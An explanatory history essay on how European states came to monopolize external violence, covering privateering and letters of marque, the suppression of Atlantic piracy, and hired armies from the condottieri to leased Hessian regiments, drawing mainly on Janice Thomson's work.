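# How states came to monopolize external violence and abolished privateering

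## What it means for states to monopolize external violence

Around 1700 a European merchant could lawfully make war for profit. If his king was at war and had granted him a commission, he could arm a ship with his own money, capture enemy merchant vessels and keep some or all of the proceeds. By 1900 almost nobody except a state could lawfully use force across a border or on the high seas. States had given up licensing private warships, most explicitly in the Declaration of Paris of 1856, and had mostly stopped hiring foreign regiments and chartering trading companies that kept armies.

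External violence is organized force that a government, company or private person uses across a state's borders or on the high seas. Under what is usually called the state monopoly on external violence, only states may decide to use such force, and each state is responsible for force coming from its territory.

States' monopoly on external violence is recent, and the private violence it replaced was large in scale. In *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994), the political scientist Janice Thomson dates the age of private force to roughly the six centuries before 1900. She reports that British and American private warships took more than 2,000 vessels in the War of the Spanish Succession (1701–13). In 1711, a private French expedition defeated a Portuguese fleet and captured Rio de Janeiro.

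### The private fighters and the states around them

A privateer was a privately owned armed ship, or its captain, commissioned by a state to capture enemy shipping in wartime. The owner usually had to post a bond for good conduct, and a public warship could demand to see the commission. A pirate used force at sea without any state's authority. Because privateers and pirates differed in their authority but hardly in their conduct, the same man could be one and then the other. Thomson imagines a subject who holds a commission for a year, then loses it and so becomes a pirate. Six months later he receives an amnesty and a new commission.

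*A Few More Sovereignties*, a short review of Thomson's book, concludes that nobody could truly define pirates as the enemies of all nations until privateering had ended. That is a little too strong, because England made piracy high treason in 1413. But England's law was aimed at its own pirates, and it was hard for states to agree on how to treat everyone's pirates while they were sponsoring sea raiders themselves.

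A mercenary is a soldier who fights for pay for a foreign state, but the limits of the term have always been disputed. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel (1758), in *Of War*, book three of *The Law of Nations*, defined mercenaries as foreigners who volunteer to serve a state for money. He excluded Swiss troops who served foreign powers under treaties with their home cantons. He considered them auxiliaries, even though the foreign sovereign paid them. Thomson leaves motive out of her definition because, she argues, nobody can determine why an individual soldier fights. She uses "mercenarism" for the practices of enlisting in a foreign army and recruiting for one.

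Chartered companies were trading companies whose state charters also let them govern, make treaties or wage war. The Dutch East India Company's charter of 1602 allowed it to make alliances, fight defensive wars and build fortresses in the region where it traded. Liberty Fund's *Grotius & the Freedom of the Seas* explains that the Dutch lawyer Hugo Grotius defended the capture of a Portuguese ship, the *Santa Catarina*, as an act of just war whose spoils belonged to the company.

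A belligerent is a state that is party to a war, and a neutral is a state that stays out of it. The distinction caused constant trouble at sea because belligerents shipped goods in neutral vessels to keep them safe, which gave privateers seeking profit a strong reason to stop neutral vessels as well as enemy ones.

### Weber's state and Thomson's question

Most discussions of states and violence begin with the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined the modern state in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) as the community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a particular territory. By "legitimate", Weber meant that the state monopolizes the right to use force, even though plenty of people in any country use it without permission. He added that other institutions and individuals have that right only to the extent that the state permits.

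This definition concerns force within a state's own territory. Weber was writing about domination, or how rulers get the people inside a territory to obey, and the history he sketched is also domestic. In it, the prince takes over the powers of the vassals and other lords who had once paid for their own arms, courts and followers, until no official personally owns the war machines he controls.

A king could complete that process and still send private warships against his neighbours. Privateers used force with a state's permission, which the definition allows, so a state can hold Weber's monopoly in full while its merchants fight abroad for money.

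In her book, Thomson asks how states gained control over the violence that leaves their territory, a change she attributes mainly to pressure from other states. The sociologist Charles Tilly had already described how rulers disarmed rivals within their borders, including urban militias, regional lords and private armies. Thomson compares definitions of the state by Weber, Tilly and the sociologist Anthony Giddens, and finds that only Giddens's includes control over external violence.

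Thomson takes the differences among these definitions as a sign that the state itself had changed over time. This inference is weak because Weber left external control out of his definition even though he published it in 1919, some two decades after Thomson thinks the external monopoly was complete. Her more basic point does not depend on this inference. Control at home and control abroad are separate achievements, and a state could have one for a long time without the other.

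### Three tests of control

"Control over violence" is a loose phrase, and Thomson separates three things that it can mean.

- *Decision.* Who has the authority to choose the ends for which force goes out?
- *Ownership.* Who owns the means? These include labour, such as soldiers and the skill of their officers, and property, such as weapons and the money to keep a campaign going.
- *Allocation.* Does force reach the place of fighting by command, on mainly political grounds, or by sale, on mainly economic ones?

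Allocation is the least obvious of these. A state might send ten thousand troops to an ally because it shares the ally's cause, or it might rent the same troops to the same ally for cash. In both cases a state makes the decision and owns the troops. The cases differ only in allocation, which is by command in the first and by sale in the second.

A modern standing army is the simplest case because the state decides when to use force, owns the means and commands the troops. Before the nineteenth century, poor princes also leased regiments to richer ones. States were both supplier and customer in these deals, but payment determined where the troops fought. A privateer needed the state's authorization, in the form of a commission, but the ship, guns and crew were private. Without the commission, the same vessel would have been a pirate ship. A soldier of fortune chooses which war to fight in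 and sells his labour himself.

Thomson's chart sets each practice against only two of the tests. The entries in italics are inferences from her descriptions.

| Practice | Who decides? | Who owns the means? | Command or sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing army | State | State | *Command* |
| Leased regiment | State | *State* | Sale |
| Privateer | State, by commission | Private owner | *Closer to sale: the captures are the pay* |
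| Pirate | Private person | Private owner | *Neither: plunder, with no buyer* |
| Soldier of fortune | Private person | *The soldier, whose labour it is* | Sale |

Soldiers in leased regiments and soldiers of fortune are both commonly called mercenaries. The tests distinguish them because a prince decided where a leased regiment fought, while a soldier of fortune decided for himself.

Force can be private even when the people using it aren't fighting for money. Thomson's example is the International Brigades, the foreign volunteers who fought for the Republic in the Spanish Civil War of the 1930s. They went for political reasons, but she still classes them as nonstate because, on her reading, no state had the authority to decide whether they fought.

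According to Thomson, by 1900 states made the decisions about using external force, owned the armies that carried it out and deployed them by command. Her claim that private ownership disappeared applies to armies but not to weapons.

The international relations scholar Bryan Mabee, in *Pirates, Privateers and the Political Economy of Private Violence* (2009), thinks these categories fit poorly with the centuries she applies them to. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, a king still saw his realm much as a landowner sees his land, and Mabee argues that no separate sphere of private economic life yet existed. In his view, dividing force into "state" and "nonstate", or into force directed by authority and force driven by the market, applies a modern distinction to a period that did not have it.

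Elizabeth I was one of the backers of Francis Drake's raid on Spanish Peru, which by Thomson's figure repaid them 47 for 1. It is hard to say whether the English state made that investment or Elizabeth made it as a private individual, and it is not clear that anyone at the time would have seen the point of asking. Thomson repeatedly acknowledges that the lines between political and economic, and between state and nonstate, were blurred or absent before the nineteenth century.

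Mabee's objection most damages the allocation test, which was already the weakest of the three. A pirate has no customer, and a privateer "sells" his services only in a loose sense. The objection damages the decision test much less. Whether a captain held a valid commission was a practical question in his own day, not one that political scientists invented later, and the legal authorities Thomson cites treat the absence of competent authority as the mark of piracy. The decision test can therefore be given more weight than the other two.

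### The right to decide and the duty to answer

A state that monopolizes external violence has the exclusive right to decide on the use of force abroad and is responsible for violence that leaves its territory.

The doctrine of an exclusive right to decide is much older than 1900. Vattel held in 1758 that only the sovereign could make war, because if every citizen could use force to get justice from foreigners, any one of them could drag the whole nation into a war. He thought a person with a grievance abroad should first apply to the foreign sovereign or magistrates and, if they refused him justice, turn to his own sovereign, who was obliged to protect him.

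Yet Vattel wrote during the Seven Years' War, when many privateers were at sea. They did not contradict his rule, because the sovereign had decided on the war and private people were carrying it out with his permission. In the nineteenth century, states also accepted a restriction on themselves. As Thomson puts it, they gave up their right to authorize private violence. This goes well beyond Weber's monopoly, under which the state can permit whatever private violence it likes.

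States also used to assign responsibility differently. Vattel, for example, approved of hanging foreign recruiters who slipped into a country to enlist its subjects without permission, but he did not presume that their own sovereign had sent them. The injured state had a cause for war only if the recruiters had acted under orders. The modern rule starts from where the violence came from, rather than who ordered it, which makes it harder for a government to avoid responsibility.

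Thomson points out that states could have based responsibility on nationality instead of territory, answering for their nationals wherever they went and whomever they served. Some rulers tried to hold one another to such a rule. If an English sailor joined a ship fitted out in a French port and robbed a Spaniard, Spain would complain to England under a nationality rule and to France under a territorial one. The territorial rule gives the French government a reason to watch what leaves its harbours, whoever is on board.

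Thomson is not quite consistent about how far this responsibility goes. In her opening chapters, the state accepts responsibility for cross-border violence from its territory. In her conclusion, it accepts responsibility only for its own violence and treats the rest as unauthorized and criminal. The two versions can fit together if responsibility takes two forms. A state answers for its official acts as its own. It must also forbid and punish private attacks from its territory, and other governments will hold it to account if it lets them happen. In both versions, a state can no longer license an attack and then deny responsibility for it.

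Thomson uses the modern phrase "plausible deniability" for a policy she thinks rulers invented around the start of the seventeenth century. A ruler would let a private venture go ahead. If it succeeded, he claimed a share of the gains, and if it provoked another state, he said it was a private affair for which nobody could hold him responsible.

James I of England received this advice almost explicitly when his counsellors discussed the Virginia Company, which planned to settle land in North America that Spain claimed. If the Spaniards complained, the king could blame the company, for "it is but the attempt of private gentlemen" and the state would suffer no loss or disrepute. If the colony prospered, the gentlemen, as his subjects, would offer everything to him.

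The arrangement served the ruler but harmed nearly everyone else. A government whose ships or towns had been attacked could not tell whether the attack was an act of war or a crime, or whether to respond with a fleet or a request for punishment. The private adventurers also took a risk, since the king might actually disown them. Walter Raleigh kept raiding Spanish America after England had made peace with Spain, and was beheaded in 1618. Thomson writes that he had assumed the Crown would secretly condone the raids.

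States could most easily deny responsibility for private violence when their authorization was vague. They could not easily disown a privateer with a proper commission, because the commission was written proof of state backing. Thomson applies the idea of deniability to private violence in general, but it fits colonial ventures and quietly tolerated raids much better than licensed war at sea.

Once rulers had a duty to answer for their territory, they could no longer excuse violence by saying that private gentlemen had committed it. A king who claimed to control all force within his borders would have to explain why he had let them. Thomson does not think the temptation to use private violence disappeared. Governments were still using it when she was writing in the 1990s, but they had to do so in secret, whereas James's advisers had expected him to say openly that the venture was private.

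## Privateers as licensed naval force, 1243 to 1815

The privateer's commission grew out of both a king's wartime call for his subjects' ships and a peacetime permit that let a robbed merchant recover his losses by force.

### The king's war and the merchant's grievance

In February 1243 Henry III of England was in Bordeaux, at war with France. The *Calendar of Patent Rolls* for 1243 (1906), a printed summary of royal letters, records that he asked Winchelsea, Dover and other ports on the south-east coast for all the good galleys they could provide "to grieve the king's enemies by sea and land" while the war lasted. Thomson dates the first privateers' commissions to the same year and reports that the king was to receive half the proceeds.

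Kings had shared captures with crews before 1243. In the *English Grant to the Captor of Ships, 1205*, King John promised the crews of galleys that Thomas of Galway had sent him half their gains. He also promised to pay them for their service, whereas a privateer usually had to live on what he captured.

The letter of marque was originally a peacetime permit. If French sailors robbed an English merchant, he first complained in the nearest port and then appealed to his own king, who took the matter up with the king of France, a process that could last years. If the French king refused justice or took too long, the English king could seize French merchants' goods in English ports, up to the value of the loss, or give the victim a letter of marque allowing him to make the seizure himself. The French merchant who lost his goods might have had no part in the robbery, but people at the time held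 a group responsible for its members' wrongs, and rulers had no permanent embassies through which to settle such cases. The innocent merchant could then ask his own king for the same remedy.

Henry III's truce with France in April 1243 applied the same reasoning on land. The victim of any seizure during the truce had to report it to arbitrators. If he had received no amends within two months, he could raid the offender until he got them. The truce allowed his king to help him but barred the offender's lord from helping the offender.

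Thomson writes that the English Crown issued the first letter of marque in 1295, against Portugal, although other writers date such letters to the twelfth century. She notes that private reprisals were much older than either date. The letter therefore restricted an existing practice by requiring merchants to get permission first.

The *English Letter of Reprisal Against France, 1411* shows how reprisal and licensed warfare began to merge. The admiral of England and two ambassadors had tried and failed to get justice in France for some English subjects who had lost their goods, which is the classic ground for reprisal. But the king then allowed the victims to capture the bodies and goods of "any of our enemies of France", and that is closer to a licence for war.

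In principle, reprisal and privateering remained distinct. Reprisal required a proven loss and a refusal of justice, and it ended when the victim had recovered what he was owed, whereas privateering required only a war. Thomson explains that people confused the two because each side in a war claimed to be the injured party and justified its attacks as a kind of reprisal. Once a king had declared a whole nation to be in the wrong, his subjects no longer had to prove individual losses. In 1544, during a war with France, Henry VIII authorized privateering in general and let the captors keep everything they took. "Letter of marque" eventually became an ordinary name for a privateer's commission.

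Some early captains are hard to classify as either privateers or pirates. Around 1400, John Hawley of Dartmouth, Henry Pay of Poole and John Brandon of King's Lynn seized five ships sheltering from rough seas in a harbour, and several Flemish merchants lost heavily. The historian Stephen Pistono calls them notorious privateers in one sentence and pirates in the next.

### From commission to payout

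By 1812 privateering law was elaborate, and the career of the Baltimore privateer *Comet* shows how it worked. *Privateers! Their History and Future* (Tabarrok and Nowrasteh 2015) describes the American rules and gives figures for one of the *Comet*'s prizes, the British ship *Hopewell*.

A privateer's owner began by getting a commission. Congress declared war on Britain on 18 June 1812, and the *Comet*'s owners, wealthy investors who had seen the war coming, had their commission by 29 June. Without it they could not have sold a prize. It also protected the crew, because an enemy who caught them had to treat them as prisoners of war rather than pirates.

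The owners then had to post a bond, which they would forfeit if their captain broke the rules. Congress set it at $5,000 for a ship with fewer than 150 men and $10,000 for a larger crew. At least two people with no financial stake in the voyage had to guarantee it. The American rules followed a long European tradition. France had required bonds as early as 1398, and in 1681 it set the amount at 15,000 livres and required ships to carry at least six guns.

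The government then instructed the captain to respect neutral people, ships and property and to feed and guard his prisoners. The owners added commercial orders. In January 1815, for example, the captain of the *Saranac* had orders to cruise for ten days east of Bermuda and twenty off Barbados, and to go on to Madeira only if he still had enough men to sail his prizes home.

Each capture left fewer men aboard the privateer, because the captain put a prize master and a few sailors on the captured ship and sent her to the nearest friendly port. Nobody could lawfully touch the cargo on the way. The *Comet* left Baltimore on 12 July and took her first prize, the 400-ton *Henry*, two weeks later.

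A captain who was short of men or far from port could ransom the prize instead. The captured master signed a bond on behalf of his ship's owners and in return received papers protecting the ship from other American privateers. The privateer often kept the master or one of his officers as a hostage until the owners paid. Thomas Boyle, captain of the *Comet*, ransomed at least four ships this way for $5,000 each.

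A prize that reached port came before a prize court. The captors had to prove that the ship belonged to the enemy, and the court examined its papers and questioned its officers, crew and passengers. If the court ruled for the captors, it condemned the prize, declaring the capture lawful and allowing the sale. If it found that the captors had no good reason to seize the ship, it could make the privateer's owners compensate the victims. American courts threw out the first two captures of the war because the British masters had not had time to learn of its outbreak.

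After condemning a prize, the court ordered it sold at auction. Taxes, duties and auctioneers' fees typically took half of its value. The privateer's owners usually kept half of what remained, and the captain and crew divided the other half by shares. On the *Comet*, that half came to 270 shares. Boyle set aside 13.25 of them as rewards, for example to the first man to sight a prize or to board one that resisted.

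| Rank on the *Comet* | Shares | Payout from the *Hopewell* |
|---|---|---|
| Captain | 16 | $1,686.24 |
| First lieutenant | 9 | *$948.51* |
| Captain of marines | 6 | *$632.34* |
| Able seaman | 2 | $210.78 |
| Novice | 1 | *$105.39* |

The captain's and the able seaman's payouts both come to $105.39 a share, and the figures in italics for the other ranks are calculated from that value. At that rate, the crew's half was worth about $28,500. If the owners took the other half, about $57,000 remained after deductions, and if the deductions were typical, the *Hopewell* and her cargo sold for about $114,000. An able seaman earned about seven months' ordinary wages from this one capture.

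Over the war, the *Comet*'s owners received an estimated $220,000, when a typical privateer cost about $25,000 to fit out. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh conclude that investors in privateering could expect consistent returns even though the crews were gambling, but one very profitable ship is weak evidence for this. Investors, unlike sailors, could spread their risk over several ships, but many privateers caught nothing.

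### What states gained

The early returns could be very large. Thomson puts the proceeds of Drake's raid on Peru at £2.5 million, although her source is a 1969 magazine article. The historian Kenneth Andrews, whom she also cites, provides a better measure of what Elizabethan England gained. He estimated that privateers' prizes amounted to 10 to 15 per cent of the country's total imports.

The English Crown gradually gave up its share of privateers' prizes. It took half in 1243 and nothing in 1544, when Henry VIII was trying to attract captains who had lost interest because they had to share their prizes with many officials. The prize act of 1708 let privateers keep the whole prize and added a bounty for every prisoner. In 1744 the king offered pardons to criminals who would serve on privateers. By the eighteenth century, the government wanted privateers mainly to damage enemy trade with ships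 it didn't have to build or maintain. It would hardly have made these concessions if it had mainly wanted revenue.

Thomson credits the 1708 act with raising privateering to its highest level up to that time. Gathmann and Hillmann, in *Commerce and Crime*, a draft study of British and French privateering, count nearly 7,000 privateering ships sent out from Britain between 1702 and 1783. In the War of the Austrian Succession, which Thomson dates from 1739 to 1748, privateers took an estimated 3,500 prizes. New York's privateers alone took more than 240, worth nearly £620,000.

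French privateering peaked between 1689 and 1697. War had cut off the normal Atlantic and Mediterranean trade of ports such as Saint-Malo and Dunkirk, and their merchants had little else to invest in. Gathmann and Hillmann argue from this pattern that a ruler who cannot protect his merchants' trade can let them rob the enemy's, which compensates them for their losses and keeps them loyal. Britain's trade grew through most of its eighteenth-century wars, while France's fell sharply in the Seven Years' War (1756–63) and again after 1793. Their argument would explain why France relied more heavily on privateers than Britain did.

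Thomson's claim that for France, privateers "were the navy" can't be right for the whole period, since she also quotes a historian who attributes the American victory at Yorktown in 1781 to a French fleet that kept the British from relieving their army. By her figures, each French privateer took about four prizes in the war of 1778–82 but only about one in the wars of 1793–1815. Even so, the French took some 2,100 British vessels during the Revolutionary wars.

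Writers disagree about how many privateers sailed in the American Revolution. Thomson gives 792 on the rebel side, from Edgar Maclay's 1899 history. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh give around 700 and compare them with about 100 ships in the American navy, so they also seem to be counting vessels. Totals above 2,000 are probably counts of commissions, because one ship could sail under several during a war.

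Thomson takes her figures for what these ships achieved from Maclay too.

| | Revolution, 1775–83 | War of 1812 |
|---|---|---|
| American privateers | 792 | 517 |
| British vessels taken or destroyed | 600 | 1,300 |
| Estimated value | $18 million | $39 million |
| Vessels per privateer | *0.8* | *2.5* |
| Value per vessel | *$30,000* | *$30,000* |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. The average value is exactly the same in two wars thirty years apart, which is suspicious. Maclay, or whoever supplied his figures, probably multiplied the number of ships by a standard price, so the dollar totals add little to the counts of vessels. Individual privateers also differed widely from the averages. In the War of 1812, the *Yankee* took 40 British vessels in six cruises.

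Insurance rates are better evidence of the damage because they reflect what merchants feared. According to a report Thomson cites, insurers during the Revolution charged 30 per cent for British ships in convoy and 50 per cent for those sailing alone. Maclay believed these attacks on commerce, rather than the battles of Saratoga and Yorktown, defeated Britain. Another historian, Frank Sherry, replied that privateers were almost useless against the Royal Navy, which held New York, Boston and Charleston and moved troops freely.

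Sherry's argument is more convincing, and Ross (2012) explains why in *The Provision of Naval Defense in the Early American Republic*. He argues that a public navy could help invade the enemy, prevent invasion, protect its own country's trade and attack the enemy's. Privateers only attacked enemy trade, because that was the only job that paid them. Ross draws on Tabarrok's argument that privateering was a kind of piecework. A government can easily offer a price for each captured ship, but it's much harder to know what to pay a captain for a month spent watching a harbour that no ships leave.

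Ross's division does not quite fit earlier wars. In the 1740s English privateers carried troops, scouted, escorted merchant ships and guarded the American coast. But the Seven Years' War supports his main point. English shipping losses were more than double French losses, yet France still had to accept a humiliating peace.

### Neutrals, sailors and the limits of the courts

Privateers could also make enemies for the governments that licensed them. In the 1740s French and Spanish merchants moved their goods into Dutch ships, so the British Crown let its privateers attack the Dutch, who lost nearly £1.3 million. In the next war Britain announced the Rule of 1756, which barred neutrals from trading with the French colonies unless France had guaranteed them that trade in peacetime. The rule nearly stopped French colonial trade, but neutrals retaliated and insurance rates rose for English merchants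 as well.

After a British privateer attacked a ship from neutral Prussia, the Prussian king Frederick II seized the Silesian loan, money that English lenders had advanced to him, and used the interest to compensate the injured merchants. This was much the same remedy as medieval reprisal, since lenders who had no part in the attack paid for what an English captain had done.

Privateers also competed with the navy for men. They needed much larger crews than merchant ships, to work the guns and sail prizes home. Ross points out that this demand for sailors raised the government's cost of manning its warships. Privateers' captures were also sometimes of limited use to the state. A ransomed ship went back to trading for the enemy, and a captain who tired of feeding his prisoners could release them on parole, which left the enemy with as many sailors as before.

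Writers disagree most about whether governments could control the captains they licensed. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh think they generally could. A captain who broke the rules put the bond at risk, and a court could sell the ship to pay damages. He had to bring his prize before a judge to profit from it, and American judges did rule against American captors.

Thomson's evidence from Britain points the other way. During the Seven Years' War, some British privateers seized ships that British prize courts had just released. By 1758 insurers were losing so much money that the government set a minimum size for privateers and required their owners to post proper security. The new rules drove out the small fishing boats that had caused the worst trouble, and the conduct of the larger ships improved. Yet Thomson cites a description of 1803 as the most lawless year of naval warfare in modern history, partly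 because Britain and France could not control their privateers.

Some of this disagreement comes from the cases each side has chosen. The wealthy investors who owned the *Comet* had a ship and a reputation to lose. The owner of an armed fishing boat had much less at stake, and before 1758 he often gave no adequate security. The improvement after that year supports Tabarrok and Nowrasteh's view that bonds could work, but it also shows that for some time Britain had sent out privateers without effective bonds.

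Even a good bond was small compared with a rich prize. The capture of the *Hopewell* brought the *Comet*'s owners and crew roughly eleven times the smaller American bond. The prize court was therefore the stronger control, since it could deny the captors the whole prize. But it could rule only on captures that captains brought before it, and a sailor who stole cash from a neutral ship could spend it without a court sale.

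The courts also belonged to the captor's own government. If Britain decided that a Dutch cargo could be seized, a British prize court could condemn it by proper procedure, so the procedure did not protect the Dutch owner. Henry Morgan's career shows how far a government could favor its own raiders. In 1670 England promised Spain to restrain attacks on its American possessions, but Morgan still sacked Panama with a force based in English Jamaica. The English called him a privateer, though the Spanish considered him a pirate. The English government summoned him home to answer for the raid, but knighted him and sent him back to Jamaica, where he became lieutenant-governor and a judge of the vice-admiralty court.

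### Pirates at the peace

A privateer's commission lasted only as long as the war. When peace came, governments had no further use for thousands of armed and experienced sea raiders. Many of these men, like Thomson's imagined subject, went from commission to piracy to amnesty and back again. Thomson writes that governments made only half-hearted attempts to stop them between wars.

The best-known case followed the War of the Spanish Succession, which ended for Britain in 1713. Some of the men released when the war ended had spent up to ten years raiding ships and had little other experience. In 1716 Henry Jennings, whom the authorities had expelled from Jamaica for causing a diplomatic incident with Spain, led a group of pirates to New Providence in the Bahamas. Within months about 2,000 men were living there and attacking ships in the West Indies and off Virginia and the Carolinas.

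The peace of 1713, which left privateers unemployed, only partly explains the piracy that followed. Thomson also reports that nine out of ten of the 3,000 pirates on New Providence in 1718 were out-of-work logwood cutters. They had cut this tree, a source of dye, in the Yucatán until Spain drove them out. Some may have been privateers earlier in their lives, but the immediate reason they needed a new living was that they had lost their work as cutters.

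Britain had already suppressed some piracy twenty years earlier. In the 1690s pirates based in Madagascar sold their plunder through merchants in North America, and Benjamin Fletcher, the governor of New York, sold protection to pirates and invited some of them to dinner. English law required piracy trials to take place in England, so colonies often ignored the law or held irregular trials in which local juries acquitted the accused. In 1698 the Earl of Bellomont replaced Fletcher, seized the pirate traders' ships and dismissed their friends from office. An act of 1699 allowed vice-admiralty courts in the colonies to try pirates and threatened uncooperative colonies with the loss of their charters. By 1701 the trade in pirated goods had almost disappeared.

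The government first offered the pirates of New Providence a pardon. Officials read it out on the island in December 1717, and about 450 men, including Jennings, accepted. Navy captains, however, refused to take orders from colonial governors, and some made money by charging frightened merchants for escorts. A group of English merchants then leased the Bahamas from the Crown and asked it to appoint Woodes Rogers, a former privateer, as governor.

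About half the pirates left when they heard that Rogers was coming. He arrived in July 1718 with four warships and only 100 soldiers, too few to defeat the rest by force. He let men who accepted the pardon keep what they had stolen and offered free land to those who had no loot, though few took to farming. He also pardoned two of the best-known captains and licensed them as privateers to defend the island. Then an epidemic killed most of his settlers, the navy left and many of the pirates went back to piracy.

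Several things rescued Rogers. The captains Blackbeard and Stede Bonnet died violently in the Carolinas, which frightened some of the other pirates. Rogers began trying pirates without the Crown's authorization. When Britain went to war with Spain again, many pirates accepted a new amnesty and became privateers, and Rogers used the war to rebuild the island's defences. In 1721 Parliament made it piracy to trade with pirates or supply them, and introduced rewards for merchant sailors who fought back and punishments for those who didn't. Some pirates who had left New Providence moved to Madagascar, but a small naval squadron drove most of them away without capturing anyone, and they no longer had American merchants to buy their plunder. Piracy had ended in the Bahamas by mid-1729, and Thomson considers the great age of Atlantic piracy over by 1730.

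Thomson's chronology supports a weaker claim than her conclusion that privateering produced the problem of piracy. Privateering exceeded its earlier levels after 1730. Britain and its colonies sent out many privateers in the 1740s and again in the Seven Years' War, then discharged their crews in 1748 and 1763, but no pirate base like New Providence emerged afterward. Men who had learned to rob ships in wartime could live by piracy only if they also had a harbour, merchants who would buy from them and juries that would acquit them. Britain removed all three while continuing to issue privateering commissions.

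## Hired armies and the turn to citizen soldiers, 1300s to 1870

Medieval kings hired soldiers because their vassals owed them little military service. A knight served about forty days a year and did not have to serve abroad, so a feudal army could defend a kingdom but could hardly fight a long campaign outside it. In the twelfth century the English king began letting men pay a fee called scutage instead of serving, and he used the money to hire soldiers wherever he could find them. Thomson concludes that rulers created the European market for mercenaries largely to escape the limits of feudal service.

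### Captains under contract

The first large sellers of military force were the Free Companies, bands of soldiers that flourished between 1300 and 1450 and hired themselves out as whole units. They could be dangerous to their employers. The Grand Catalan Company, with about 6,500 men, served the duke of Athens, then turned on him in 1311 and set up its own duchy, which lasted sixty-three years.

After the battle of Marino in 1379, the foreign companies in Italy gave way to the condottieri, captains who were mostly Italian and increasingly noble. Their name comes from the *condotta*, the contract between a captain and the city or prince hiring him. It typically set how many men he would bring, how long they would serve and what they would be paid, and it often gave the employer an option to extend. The captain recruited the men, so a city could have an army for a season and stop paying for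 it when peace came.

The contract gave the employer little protection against a stronger captain. Rich, united cities such as Florence mostly kept their captains loyal, but in smaller, divided places such as Lucca, captains sometimes overthrew the government. Francesco Sforza, who had fought both for and against Milan, made himself its duke in 1450. Established rulers also hired themselves out as captains.

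Kings with larger revenues could instead absorb foreign mercenaries into their own standing armies, as Charles VII of France began doing in 1445. Other monarchs later did the same or bought whole units from fellow rulers.

### Wallenstein and the case for contractors

Between about 1560 and 1660, private contractors did far more than recruit soldiers. The historian David Parrott, in *The Business of War* (2012), calls this "military enterprise" and distinguishes it from hiring mercenaries to fill the ranks of a state's army. Commanders borrowed from their own creditors to raise troops, and bought food, clothing and weapons through networks of merchants and manufacturers. Rulers also contracted out fortress building, garrisons and entire naval operations. The commanders and their agents then recovered their costs, by force if necessary, and sometimes from the territory of the ruler who employed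 them.

The hiring of private forces peaked during the Thirty Years' War (1618–48). According to *The Ultimate Military Entrepreneur*, a popular article, the Amsterdam capitalist Louis de Geer supplied Sweden with a complete navy, including sailors and admirals. Count Ernst von Mansfeld raised an army for the ruler of the Palatinate and, when his employer lost, offered it to the highest bidder.

Albrecht von Wallenstein, a Bohemian nobleman, ran the largest of these businesses. In 1625 he undertook to raise an army for the Holy Roman Emperor, Ferdinand II, who could not afford one. He used his own lands, some 2,000 square miles, as its base, and he and the emperor's government shared the work of collecting the money to pay for it. One historian whom Thomson quotes considers his army the biggest and best organized private enterprise in Europe before the twentieth century.

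It also frightened his employer, Emperor Ferdinand. Wallenstein's contemporaries suspected him of trying to found a state of his own, and in 1634, when Ferdinand believed Wallenstein was negotiating with the enemy, officers loyal to the emperor killed him. Ferdinand had no safe way to dismiss a man who had supplied so much of his army. Yet many of Wallenstein's officers obeyed the emperor once they had to choose, so Ferdinand still had some authority to decide how the army was used, even though Wallenstein had provided most of the means.

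Parrott argues that contracting with such men gave governments an organizational reach they could not have achieved with their own officials. He thinks historians are wrong when they assume, as they tend to, that any gain for private force is a loss for state power. In an interview with his publisher, *David Parrott on 'The Business of War'* (Cambridge University Press, 2012), he adds that contractors were more flexible than state administrations, made better use of scarce resources and were better at matching the aims of a war to the means available. Merchants already knew how to move grain and gunpowder across Europe. He contrasts this with France, which was reluctant to let its own subjects become full military enterprisers and, in his view, fought much less effectively than its resources should have allowed until 1660.

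The French example supports him less than it seems to, because France came out of its long war with Spain in 1659 as the stronger power. His general point is better supported. Less than a tenth of the Swedish army was Swedish when King Gustavus Adolphus died in 1632, and Sweden had too few people to fight in Germany on that scale with its own subjects alone. The historian Neil Younger, reviewing the book, found it convincing that private enterprise was almost everywhere in early modern warfare and filled many of the gaps left by weak states.

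Parrott concedes that rulers gave up considerable control in exchange. But if he is even roughly right about performance, poor fighting alone doesn't explain why states abandoned hired armies. He regards the wholly state-run army, which he dates from roughly 1760 to 1960, as the anomaly in European history.

### Regiments for rent

After the Thirty Years' War, rulers kept more of their troops in permanent service, and some began leasing them to other states. According to Thomson, the first such deal came in the 1660s, when a German prince leased a regiment to Venice. Other German princes followed. Hesse-Cassel, a small state in central Germany, depended on this trade for income. The Netherlands, England and Venice subsidized its army for almost forty years, and in 1727 Britain took over all of it. In the 1750s a landgrave of Hesse-Cassel said, "These troops are our Peru," comparing them to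 Spain's silver mines there.

When the American colonies rebelled, Britain first tried to hire 20,000 Russian soldiers, but Catherine the Great refused. It also tried to hire the Scots Brigade, a Dutch unit with Scottish officers and soldiers from all over Europe. In January 1776 it turned again to Hesse-Cassel, which agreed by treaty to supply about 12,000 men. Britain paid the landgrave 30 crowns in "levy money" for each man, to cover the cost of raising him, and a subsidy of 450,000 crowns a year, or about £108,000. The subsidy came to about £9 a year per soldier, and Britain paid the soldiers' wages as well.

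Leasing was only one of the ways in which foreigners entered eighteenth-century armies. Thomson collects these estimates of their share.

| Army | Foreigners as a share of the army |
|---|---|
| Prussia | 34% (1713–40), 66% (1743), 56% (1768), 50% (1786) |
| Britain | 24% (1695), 54% (1701), 38% (1760s), 32% (1778) |
| France | 25% (1756–63), 22% (1789), 33% ("pre-Revolution") |
| Spain | 25% (1751), 14% (1799) |

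Thomson gives the range as at least a quarter and as much as 60 per cent, although her own table runs from 14 to 66. The two late figures for France are also unlikely to both be right. More seriously, the rows measure different things. Prussia's foreigners were largely individuals serving in Prussian regiments, and many came from other German states, where Frederick the Great recruited heavily. When the Seven Years' War began, he tried to absorb the entire Saxon army into his own. Most of Britain's foreigners served in complete regiments that it rented for a war and sent home afterward.

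The British figure for 1701 is the most doubtful. At the start of the War of the Spanish Succession, England promised its allies 40,000 men for the Low Countries, of whom 18,000 were to be British and 22,000, or 55 per cent, foreign. Thomson's figure of 54 per cent therefore probably describes this one field force and not the whole army. This makes the British row good evidence that Britain fought its continental wars with hired Germans and Dutchmen, but poor evidence of the makeup of its permanent army.

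### The citizen army and how it won its reputation

The change began in France, where the revolutionary National Assembly declared in 1789 that protecting citizens' rights required a public force. It hoped for volunteers, but too few came forward. By 1793, with France at war, the government was calling on all citizens to serve the war effort and could conscript unmarried men between eighteen and twenty-five. By early 1795 French armies had conquered Belgium, the Dutch Republic and the left bank of the Rhine.

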